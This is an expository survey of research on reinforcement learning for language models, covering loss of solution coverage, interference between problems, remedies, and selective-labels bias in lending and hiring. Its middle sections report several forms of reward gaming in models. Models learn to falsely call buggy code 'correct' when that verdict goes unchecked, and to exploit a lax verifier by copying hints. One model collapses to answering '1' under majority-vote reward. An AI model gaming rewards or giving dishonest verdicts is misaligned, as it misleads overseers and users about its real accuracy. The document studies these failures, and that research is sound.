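The loss of coverage is part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, given enough attempts, the base models they tested solved more problems than the trained versions. The argument, often called the sharpening view and summarised by Zhu and colleagues, is that training against a verifier mainly moves probability towards answers that earn reward and does not create new reasoning abilities.

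In reply, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) studied much longer training. According to Tang and colleagues, it argues that training can uncover ways of reasoning that the base model does not produce even when sampled repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, on this view, coverage shrinks because researchers stop training too early and because some base models are already too specialised.

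A rerun of the first experiment in this section suggests that longer training can also be the problem. Chen and colleagues, who published their account of overtraining in June 2026, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 7,500 problems for 20 passes (epochs). During training, the share of problems on which at least seven of eight answers were right rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth epoch, accuracy rose from 69% to 77% on the training problems but stayed around 72% on validation problems. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

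These results show that the number of training steps is not enough to predict whether coverage will grow or shrink. They do not refute *ProRL*, because training for more epochs on the same easy problems differs from training for more steps on new material.

Chen and colleagues then looked for gains hidden by the average. They listed the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each epoch. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Chance explains part of the change in both directions. If a model of unchanged ability gets one right answer across two sets of 256 attempts, that answer is equally likely to fall in either set, so one new success proves little. If it gets five right answers, all five would fall in the second set only about 3% of the time.

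In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied which problems the model learned from. Updating only on problems where all eight answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's level on hard benchmarks. Updating only on problems with some right answers tended to lower coverage, and more so as the success rate on those problems rose. Under GRPO, a group of eight wrong answers gives no learning signal, but here each one counted as −1, so the gain in coverage came from penalties alone. This fits the earlier finding about negative-only training.

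The newly solved problems are not necessarily evidence of a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts still has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems that these tests count as "unsolvable" are only very hard for the model. If training raises the success rate on such a problem from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10, a supporter of the sharpening view can say that the solution was there all along. But a user who can make only ten attempts has gained something that was out of reach in practice. The dispute is partly about whether making a rare solution common counts as a new ability, and testing at a different value of k cannot settle that.

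Tang and colleagues tried to measure sharpening and discovery in the text of the answers. For sharpening, they counted how many short word sequences in each answer had already appeared in earlier right answers, and for discovery, how many had never appeared before. Positive-only training scored highest on sharpening and negative-only training on discovery. The discovery measure is weak because garbled text also contains many new sequences.

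### How training on one problem damages another

The no-free-lunch theorem predicts losses when problems share strategies and training favours the strategy with the best average. Nguyen and colleagues observed something similar when they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and a small Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the run they analyse most closely, average accuracy rose throughout, but pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps.

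They measured interference between problems directly. Before training, the base model wrote four answers to each problem in a probe set. After each update, the researchers checked whether the right answers to other problems had become more or less likely. To a first approximation, the change in the logarithm of such an answer's probability is

learning rate × similarity × score,

where the score is positive for a rewarded answer, and the similarity compares how the two answers depend on the model's parameters. If the similarity is negative, rewarding an answer to one problem makes the answer to the other less likely. Over the run, updates increasingly lowered the probability of the base model's right answers to other problems.

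Pairs of checkpoints with more of this interference also had larger drops in coverage. This correlation is only moderate evidence that the interference causes the drops, because both grow during training and would be correlated even if something else caused them.

A more concrete case comes from Minerva, a benchmark of undergraduate science and mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math can solve problems in ordinary language or by writing program code. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. As training progressed, the model almost stopped using code, even on Minerva, instead of learning when to use each method. The 7B model's pass@256 on Minerva fell from 66.9% to 60.7%, although its pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4%.

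Common safeguards did little to prevent this. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far an update can change the probability of answers in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of answers exceeding the limit stayed stable inside the batch but grew steadily on the probe problems, where clipping is not applied.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found the same spillover by comparing the answers repeatedly sampled for each training problem during a GRPO run with an equal number from the unchanged base model. At first the model in training solved new problems faster, but it later fell behind and ended up solving fewer of the training problems than the base model.

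The trained model also tried fewer distinct answers on problems it had never solved. GRPO's reward signal is zero on those problems, so the loss of variety must have come from training on the others. This is stronger evidence of interference than the correlation between checkpoints. The comparison is imperfect because the trained model's unsolved problems were not exactly the same as the base model's.

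### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. Chen and colleagues tested this and several other remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same evaluation, so the results can be compared directly. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent. All four remedies reduce the weight on right answers, as Zhu and colleagues proposed.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
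|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| Weighted reward, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| Same, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| Same, skipping problems with 6 or more of 8 right | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

The weighted reward did not fully protect coverage here. It lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench by 4.8 points, though training with equal weights lowered it much more, to 68.7%. The nearly perfect result in the first paper came from a benchmark where the base model already solved 97% of problems and the training data were of the same kind.

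Stopping after five epochs recovered most of the lost coverage with a quarter of the training, but lowered pass@1 by two to three points. Skipping the easiest problems had a similar effect on coverage and lowered pass@1 by 0.6 to 3.9 points.

Bayesian Boundary Gating, Chen and colleagues' own method, chooses problems more finely. It uses the number of right answers out of eight to estimate how much further improvement on a problem would raise pass@16. It skips any problem with four or more right answers, and a problem with none counts about three times as much as a problem with one. Coverage matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on all three benchmarks, but pass@1 was about one to two points lower than in the full weighted run. The method also has to generate answers to many problems that it then discards.

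Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the paper lists the weighted reward's pass@256 on OlympiadBench as 73.7% in one table and 74.6% in another. Differences of a point or less between remedies are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, called SELF, also concentrates on hard problems, training only on those that the model gets wrong when it always picks the most likely next token. In place of the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, it uses one that grows when the model stops giving answers the base model used to give. With the 7B model, pass@256 on Minerva was 71.7%, compared with 66.9% for the base model and 60.7% for GRPO, and pass@1 was one point higher than GRPO's. On the 500-problem MATH test, SELF scored half a point lower than GRPO on pass@1 and five points higher on pass@256. But the small Llama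 model still fell two points short of its base model's coverage on AIME 2024, as did the smaller Qwen model on Minerva.

Song and colleagues instead rewarded the model for trying new final answers. This is feasible in mathematics because even many attempts at a problem produced fewer than 50 distinct final answers on average. An answer the model has given N times to the same problem receives a bonus of 1/√N. The update changes the reasoning but not the final answer itself, to stop the model from getting the bonus by attaching odd answers to the same reasoning.

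The plain bonus helped the model solve more training problems, but it did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the model back to answers already found to be wrong, since even the tenth visit to a wrong answer earns a bonus of 0.32. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus fixes this by making it positive for the first three visits, zero for the fourth and negative after that. The method switches the bonus off when all the answers in a group are right, because it would otherwise penalise the model for repeating the correct answer.

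Another version penalises repeated answers within the same batch, more to keep the finished model's answers varied than to encourage search during training. Both versions beat GRPO at nearly every number of attempts up to 32 on one Llama and one Qwen model, with results averaged over three runs per setting. The exception was an early checkpoint of the Qwen model, where the extra exploration temporarily lowered pass@1.

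A bonus for new final answers can't preserve different ways of reaching the same answer, because two valid derivations of the same number count as one. Lochab and colleagues propose weighting correct solutions equally, which addresses that loss directly, but anyone applying this in a real training run has to decide when two solutions are different enough to count separately.

### Lucky guesses and scoring rules

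All of these comparisons use pass@k to measure what a model can solve, but the verifiers check only final answers, and a model can hit the right one by luck. The risk is largest on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random from that range would be right 0.1% of the time, so it would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024.

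Nguyen and colleagues tested a Llama model on AIME 2025 before and after GRPO. Before, it scored 0.32% at one attempt and 48% at 1,024. After, it scored 0.38% and 25%. Random guessing would have scored above 48% at 1,024 attempts, so the fall may only show that GRPO made the model's guesses less varied, rather than a severe loss of ability. The losses on MATH are harder to explain this way, because positive-only training already trailed the base model at four attempts, when lucky guesses are much less likely to affect the score.

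Scoring rules also affect the results. Chen and colleagues accept a response if any of the answers it marks as final is correct, which helped the base model on every benchmark. They attribute part of the early gain from training to better presentation of answers rather than better reasoning. Under their rules, the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 24.4% on Minerva with one attempt and 80.9% with 256. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 11.6% and 66.9%. The 14-point gap in coverage at 256 attempts is more than twice the loss that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to GRPO on that benchmark, so coverage figures from different papers can't safely be ranked together.

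The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, most belong to the Qwen family, and nearly all the training problems are mathematical. In the one comparison of sizes here, Nguyen and colleagues report that coverage under GRPO tended to shrink more in the larger of their two Qwen models. This gives no evidence that size helps, though much larger models may have more good alternatives for a penalty to strengthen, or may distinguish between problems well enough to avoid some of the interference.

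## Training experiments in which the reward favours an unsupported answer

A verifier that checks only final answers sometimes rewards a lucky guess. Other training setups reward a verdict that nobody has checked, or reward agreement instead of correctness. A model trained in any of these ways may give a wrong answer because it cannot find the right one, or because the wrong one gets a higher reward. Better reasoning corrects the first kind of error but may not correct the second.

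### When an unchecked verdict pays more than a checked one

In Bottman and Oblomkov's code experiment, the model earns a reward b for answering "correct", which is not checked, and a reward r for answering "buggy" with a working counterexample. If the model finds a counterexample with probability p when a function is buggy, an honest attempt on that function earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is that training preserves honesty when pr is greater than b.

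The Qwen code model's honest attempts to find a counterexample initially succeeded with probability p = 0.735. Answering "correct" earned b = 0.3, so the break-even reward r for a successful attempt was 0.3/0.735, or 0.41. At r = 0.33, an attempt earns 0.24 on average, less than answering "correct". Suppose four of eight answers to a buggy function say "correct" and the other four attempt a counterexample. The group's average reward is then 0.27, so "correct" scores +0.03 relative to that average and an attempt scores −0.03 on average. At r = 0.51, an attempt earns 0.375 on average, so attempts score above the group average and "correct" scores below it. Unlike positive-only training, this method penalises failure, but it still gives a false "correct" a reward of 0.3 instead of treating it as a failure.

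Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on three tasks:

- In the code task, half of the short Python functions contained a single change that made them fail a hidden test.
- In a logic task, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. "Yes" earned b even without a valid proof, and "no" earned r only with a full list of everything that did follow. A program could have checked both verdicts, but the researchers left "yes" unchecked on purpose so that it would behave like "correct" in the code task.
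- In grade-school mathematics, "I don't know" had a guaranteed payoff and an answer paid only if it was right.

The experiments covered seven combinations of task and starting model. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. The table shows where the code runs ended.

| Ratio pr/b | Qwen: buggy functions called buggy | Qwen: correct functions called correct | Phi: buggy functions called buggy | Phi: correct functions called correct |
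|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The threshold is less exact than the formula makes it look. Each code result comes from one run, and no code run tested a ratio between 0.95 and 1.25. The training also left out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. For one of the logic models, the researchers calculate that this division would move the break-even point from pr = b to r = b.

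### How training on correct functions changes the verdict on buggy ones

In the runs at 1.25, the Qwen model's detection of buggy functions fell from 66% to zero within 30 updates and then climbed back to 39%. The correct functions in the training set caused the fall. They have no counterexample, so answering "buggy" on them earns nothing and training makes "correct" more common. Because the model uses the same parameters for all functions, "correct" also becomes more common on buggy ones, an effect the simple comparison omits. This pressure fades once the model nearly always calls correct functions correct, since a group of eight identical verdicts gives no signal about which verdict is better.

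Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by training the same model at the same ratio on buggy functions alone. After ten updates it detected 92% of them, compared with 26% in the mixed run. But because the training included no correct functions to reinforce the other verdict, the model called every correct function buggy by the 30th update.

The opposite error at a ratio of 3 has a similar cause. If half the functions are buggy and a model cannot tell them from correct ones, always answering "buggy" earns pr/2 on average and always answering "correct" earns b, so "buggy" earns more once pr/b exceeds 2. The real models could partly tell them apart, but measurements before training showed that an update on one kind of function moved the verdicts on both kinds almost equally. From those measurements, the researchers predicted that verdicts on correct functions would start to get worse at a ratio of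 about 2.2.

The reward therefore favours the errors at only one end of the table. Below the threshold, a false "correct" earns more than an honest attempt. At a ratio of 3, calling a correct function buggy earns nothing, while calling it correct would have earned 0.3. That error is a side effect of the large reward for finding bugs.

### Why a real check can rescue a run

A checker also creates an incentive to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov isolated this effect with a random reward, which gave r with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so better attempts were no more likely to be rewarded than poor ones.

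On the easier version of the logic task, four models were trained with each reward at a ratio of 0.95. Honesty fell at first in all eight runs. After 160 updates, the four models trained with the checker gave the honest verdict 68% to 85% of the time, and the four trained with the lottery did so at most 1% of the time. Training with the checker had raised the success rate of attempts from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the effective ratio from 0.95 to about 1.06. Nearly all of that rise came from better attempts rather than from giving up on puzzles the model tended to fail.

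The outcome depends on whether attempts improve before false answers displace them. At a ratio of 0.80, all three runs collapsed even with the checker. At 0.93, one of two runs recovered within 100 updates.

This suggests starting with a high reward and lowering it later. On a harder version of the logic task, the researchers first rewarded only answers with valid supporting work, which raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to a lower reward, at which the original model's ratio was 0.92. Three runs from the improved model ended 78% to 82% honest, while three runs that used the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. The three successful runs all began from the same improved model, so they are weaker evidence than three separate trials.

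### Whether a collapsed model is mistaken

A model that always answers "yes" might have lost the ability to recognise when the correct answer is "no". Bottman and Oblomkov tested for that ability with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe on the easier logic task before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

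Given a random "yes" puzzle and a random "no" puzzle, the probe scores the "yes" puzzle higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The collapsed models therefore still represent the difference between true and false, although it no longer determines their answers. This is good evidence that the collapse isn't simply due to an inability to tell the two apart.

However, the scores for "no" puzzles had all risen. With its original cut-off, the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as "yes", in line with the models' false answers. The ranking was intact, but getting the right verdicts from it would have required a new cut-off. The researchers tried the probe on only this one task, and a probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

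### When guessing always pays

The same comparison applies to a model that can say "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and both abstaining and a wrong answer earn 0, a model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average by guessing. Even a model that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly would guess every time. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits Kalai and colleagues (2025) with applying this argument to language models. According to that argument, models state falsehoods confidently partly because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over honest abstention.

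Bottman and Oblomkov report that Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that reinforcement training also made models less likely than before to refuse mathematics problems that have no answer. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, made the models refuse them again.

The usual remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If the penalty is λ, a model that is right with probability q scores q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering, which is positive when q is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 4.5 above 82%. An ideal decision-maker would answer only the questions where its confidence exceeds this threshold, and all of them.

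### How a penalty for errors can silence a model

Che and colleagues show that training by small updates can miss this ideal policy. In one simulation, a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. With a penalty of 4.5 for each wrong answer, answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one. Answering everything loses about 1.5 per question. A model that changes its willingness to answer on all questions together therefore gains by answering less, even though the easy questions are worth answering.

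The model could still learn to treat the two kinds differently, but it gets the evidence it needs only when it answers. If it stays silent, no reward shows that its answer would have been right, just as a bank that refuses a borrower never sees whether the loan would have been repaid. If a is the probability of answering, the learning signal is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000 attempts.

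The penalty for moving away from the base model is meant to pull the trained model back, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor. For a base model that answers 88% of the time, the pull is more than fifty times weaker when the trained model answers 0.1% of the time than when it answers 50% of the time. The average reward still rises towards zero, because silence is not penalised, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

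GRPO's scoring adds another distortion. Once answers are rare, a group of eight responses usually contains at most one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer a score of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, so the penalty is effectively 1. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to favour answering only above 82% confidence, but the updates now favour answering whenever confidence is above 50%.

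Che and colleagues tested the main prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, using a simpler scoring rule without that division. The model's first token decided whether it would answer or refuse. They tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind it usually got right. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

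A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median stayed at 100%, which shows that penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. The model knew the answers to the easy questions and would have received more reward for giving them. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten updates, but it started again about 6,000 updates later, so the collapse need not be permanent.

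Other experiments suggest that the size of the penalty matters. In the grade-school mathematics task, Bottman and Oblomkov started with a model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. It kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. They also cite Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that one penalty made abstention temporarily excessive and a harsher one made it complete. Some published methods with a penalty of 1 have reduced false answers without refusals escalating uncontrollably. Che and colleagues note that their theory predicts collapse only when answering everything loses reward on average, and they built their training mixtures to meet that condition.

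### Training a confidence report instead

The fix removes abstention from training, so the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus α if the answer is right. After training, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is too low. Because the model always answers during training, it keeps receiving evidence about every question.

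The bonus for a correct answer, α, has to be larger than 1. Without the bonus, a model whose stated confidence q matches its accuracy scores 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.76 when it is right 40% of the time and 0.91 when it is right 10% of the time. It could therefore raise its score by getting more hard questions wrong and reporting lower confidence. With α = 2, the averages become 1.56 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

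On the same training mixture, this method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%. The share of answers that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state through a trained linear layer, so these runs do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. They also did not test refusals written in free text, which is how chat assistants usually decline.

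### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Checked answers are hard to collect, so some researchers have the model answer each problem several times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. This can work at first if the most common answer is usually right. But if a model gives a particular wrong answer on half its attempts and the right one on 30%, the wrong answer will usually be the most common, and training will make the model give it more often.

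In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to an apparent maximum of 2 (one point for agreement and one for the required format), while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem. About 2.4% of the true answers are 1, so always answering "1" would give the same accuracy.

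The proof by Ye and colleagues relies on shared parameters to explain how the same answer spread to all the problems. An update that makes "1" more likely on some problems also makes it more likely on others, where it then wins more votes. Once all eight answers agree, every GRPO score is zero and the reward no longer moves the model away from that answer. This resembles the delivery robot's lock-in, except that the locked-in policy here earns the highest reward available.

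In one printed example, the model's final answer does not follow from its reasoning. The problem asks for the sum of two values, and the model correctly finds −2/3 and −1 and adds them to get −5/3, but then gives the rewarded answer, "1". The aggregate data also suggest that training changed answers more than reasoning, because the probabilities of answer tokens moved much further from the base model than those of reasoning tokens.

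Ye and colleagues' main remedy still uses votes but excludes the final answer from the update, so training can change only the reasoning that leads to it. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, declined gradually when they received half, and collapsed rapidly when they received three quarters. With the answer fully excluded and a finer-grained vote, the model averaged 35.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for training on the true answers and 32.6% for plain majority voting at its best checkpoint before the collapse.

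The remedy does not correct a majority answer that is wrong. Collecting 64 answers per problem instead of eight barely changed the results, presumably because the extra answers come from the same model and share its errors. The problem is less severe with a stronger starting model. With Qwen3-14B-Base, majority voting raised validation accuracy from 76.3% to 79.8% before accuracy fell to 75.1%.

Other rewards used in place of checking the answer also failed. When Ye and colleagues used separate models to score the reasoning, accuracy fell from about 53% to 2% or less within roughly 40 updates. In a test on writing tasks, they rewarded the model for being certain of its answer, and it learned to answer nearly every prompt with three dots.

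### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A program that tests answers against known solutions is safer than a vote, but it can still accept wrong answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of the model's answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, the model's average reward is p but its true accuracy is p(1 − q).

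Suppose p is 60% and q is 50%, so accuracy is 30%. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.5 points of accuracy, and raising q by one point removes 0.6 points. Accuracy therefore falls while reward rises whenever q rises by more than about 0.83 points for each point that p rises.

The verifier gives the same reward for a correct answer as for an accepted error, but training can still make one more common relative to the other. Accepted errors contribute more to each update when they are already common, much as common correct answers displace rare ones. An update that separates accepted answers from rejected ones may also happen to favour accepted errors over correct answers. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

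They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

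This experiment shows that the mechanism is enough to destroy accuracy, but not how often that happens, because the researchers supplied the shortcut and taught the model to use it. Helff and colleagues (2026), whom Moya and colleagues cite, studied a less artificial case. Their models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but often just listed each example's label, which the verifier accepted.

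Some verifier errors are less harmful. Bottman and Oblomkov describe an analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), in which a noisy verifier reverses learning only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The copied hint was harmful without meeting that condition, because the verifier always accepted both the hint and correct answers. A consistent gap in the checks gives a model a particular wrong answer to learn, which random errors do not.

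### What an audit adds

Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B to a problem. Both may be correct, or only A, or only B. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so training would produce the same record. Moya and colleagues prove that no alarm based on this record alone can detect whether the accepted answers include errors. Nor can any correction based on it be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. Making B rarer, for example, would reduce errors if only A is correct, but would reduce correct answers if only B is.

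The proof assumes no outside knowledge, but people often have some. Anyone who knows that different problems have different answers would notice if a model answered "1" to every one. Errors in code that passes every available test are harder to spot.

To reduce these errors, Moya and colleagues check whether some of the accepted answers are correct and add a correction that makes the known errors less likely. Before applying the correction, they remove any part of it that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Making errors rarer then makes correct answers more common, instead of just lowering the number of accepted answers. In the digit task, checking every accepted answer raised accuracy on test problems to 97.2%, and checking a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

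The theorem behind this result requires audits that cover every accepted error the model might produce, so it does not guarantee the success with a quarter. That success may depend on the similarity of the errors, since every copied hint was the same kind of shortcut and an audit of one carried over easily to the rest. A model that exploited many unrelated gaps would probably need more audits, and each audit requires a person or a better program that can tell whether the answer is right.

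## Lending and hiring, where results are seen only after approval

A bank cannot check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, whereas a person auditing a language model can check any answer the model gave. Researchers call the bank's one-sided feedback the *selective labels* problem, which also affects firms deciding whom to interview.

When a borrower defaults, the bank lowers its estimate for similar applicants, so wrong approvals tend to be corrected. But the bank does not see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can go on wrongly refusing similar applicants indefinitely.

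*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes a common shortcut that makes the problem worse. Some developers of hiring software count every applicant the firm did not interview as a failure. An algorithm trained on those records treats each past rejection as evidence that the rejection was right.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in 2001. Suppose an option returns +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. A learner tries it once, leaves for good if the result is −1, and otherwise keeps trying it. Half of these learners leave with an estimate of −1, while the other half's estimates settle at 0. The average estimate is therefore −0.5, although every learner has correctly averaged the results it saw.

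A more patient learner, which stays until its running average falls below zero, does no better. It is certain to leave eventually, because the running total of a fair game always falls below zero at some point. Its estimate when it leaves averages about −0.57.

Many decision-makers do not abandon an option completely. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when its first choices turn it down. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains in such cases. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all the payoffs observed is −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative for 58.7% of learners.

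As with the delivery robot's recorded success rates, further results dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten further payoffs with an expected total of 0 bring the expected average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further payoff with an expected value of 0 brings the expected average only to −2/3. The two starts are equally likely, so the overall average is too low. Denrell shows that this bias occurs for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a better start always leads to a larger second sample.

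This bias shrinks as the samples grow, unlike that of a learner that stops sampling for good. With 1,000 further payoffs after a good start and 100 after a bad one, Denrell's formula gives a bias of only −0.005. A lender will get close to the truth about a group it rates poorly if it still makes the group a fair number of loans, but it may stay wrong for a long time if it makes almost none.

A Bayesian learner trusts a small sample less than a large one. It starts from a *prior*, a description of how good such options usually are, and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Denrell proves that the estimates of such learners are right on average across all the options they might meet, but most of the learners still end up too pessimistic. He simulated learners who knew that option values averaged 0 with a variance of 1, and who followed the same rule of ten more payoffs or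 one. When individual payoffs had a variance of 5, 57.7% of the learners finished with a negative estimate, although only half of the options were worse than average.

The two results are compatible because the pessimists have little evidence, so their estimates stay close to 0, while some of the optimists' estimates rise far above it. A lender with a cut-off near the average will refuse a group even if it underestimates that group only slightly.

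According to Denrell, experiments with individuals support the effect well, and other researchers have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Only someone who trusts a stranger finds out whether the trust was justified. Denrell adds that a firm can come to undervalue a university's graduates in the same way, without any prejudice or faulty reasoning. No one could tell from the records alone whether the firm's low opinion came from this effect, prejudice or faulty reasoning.

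### Why a lender that never explores can stay wrong

Wei's lender treats all applicants as alike, and its best policy can be to stop lending for good. Wei notes that when applicants differ, the problem splits, at least in principle, into a separate problem for each combination of features. A lender that sorted 10,000 past loans into 500 types would average 20 results per type, few enough that unlucky runs are common.

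Lenders can reduce this problem with a statistical model that uses evidence about one type of applicant to make predictions about another. If higher income predicts repayment among teachers, the model assumes that it does among nurses too. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies models of this kind, which predict an applicant's value from a weighted sum of features. It proves that a *greedy* learner, one that approves exactly those applicants whose current estimate exceeds the cut-off, can still stay wrong forever.

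Their proof uses one type of applicant who makes up a tenth of the population and shares no features with anyone else, so other people's results give no evidence about this type. Suppose the lender begins with 25 results for the type, individual results have a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is 0.2 above the cut-off. The lender's estimate has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2, so there is a 16% chance that it starts below the cut-off. If it does, the lender refuses everyone of this type and never sees the results that would correct the estimate. If the true value is only 0.05 above the cut-off, the chance is 40%.

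Jiang and colleagues measure the loss from a wrong decision as the distance between the applicant's true value and the cut-off. By this measure, the mistakes most likely to last cause the lender only small losses. The lender loses 0.05 for each applicant of the second type it refuses, so it has little reason to look for the error, even though each of those applicants goes without a loan.

The proposed remedy adds a bonus to each estimate before comparing it with the cut-off. The bonus is proportional to the uncertainty of the prediction, so it is larger for people unlike those the lender has approved before. For the isolated type, it is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of results so far. If the lender sets it at twice the standard error, the bonus after 25 results is 0.4, and the type whose true value is 0.2 above the cut-off now has about a 0.1% chance of an immediate refusal.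 If the type's true value is below the cut-off, further results shrink the bonus and the lender stops approving it.

A lender could instead approve everyone for a while, fit a model to the results and never update it. Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this approach. Under their bounds, halving the average loss takes eight times as many applicants, compared with four times as many for the method with the bonus.

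### Results on ten datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets in which every result is known. They fitted a first model to 5% of the cases, then presented the rest to the learner in sequence, hiding the result of any case it rejected. The table shows how much the bonus reduced the total loss compared with the greedy learner. The columns give the type of model and the share of cases whose value lay below the cut-off.

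| Dataset and prediction | Linear, 50% below | Linear, 70% below | Logistic, 50% below | Logistic, 70% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 39% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Bank (takes up a product) | 55% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 37% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime (high-crime area) | 12% | 13% | 15% | 6% |
| German Credit (good risk) | 34% | 18% | 43% | 13% |
| Blood (donates) | 26% | 28% | 16% | 26% |
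| Diabetes (shows signs) | 13% | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| EEG (eyes open or closed) | 53% | 11% | 22% | 5% |
| Australian Credit (card approval) | 29% | 31% | 7% | 0% |
| Churn (customer leaves) | 68% | 29% | 43% | 33% |

The method had the lowest loss of the seven tested in 33 of the 40 comparisons. However, much of the gain came from leniency itself rather than from directing it at unfamiliar cases. A simpler rule, which gave every case the same bonus and reduced it over time, achieved about four fifths of the improvement on the Adult data with a linear model and the 50% cut-off. Occasionally deciding at random, which can reject good cases as well as approve doubtful ones, reduced the loss by only about 1%.

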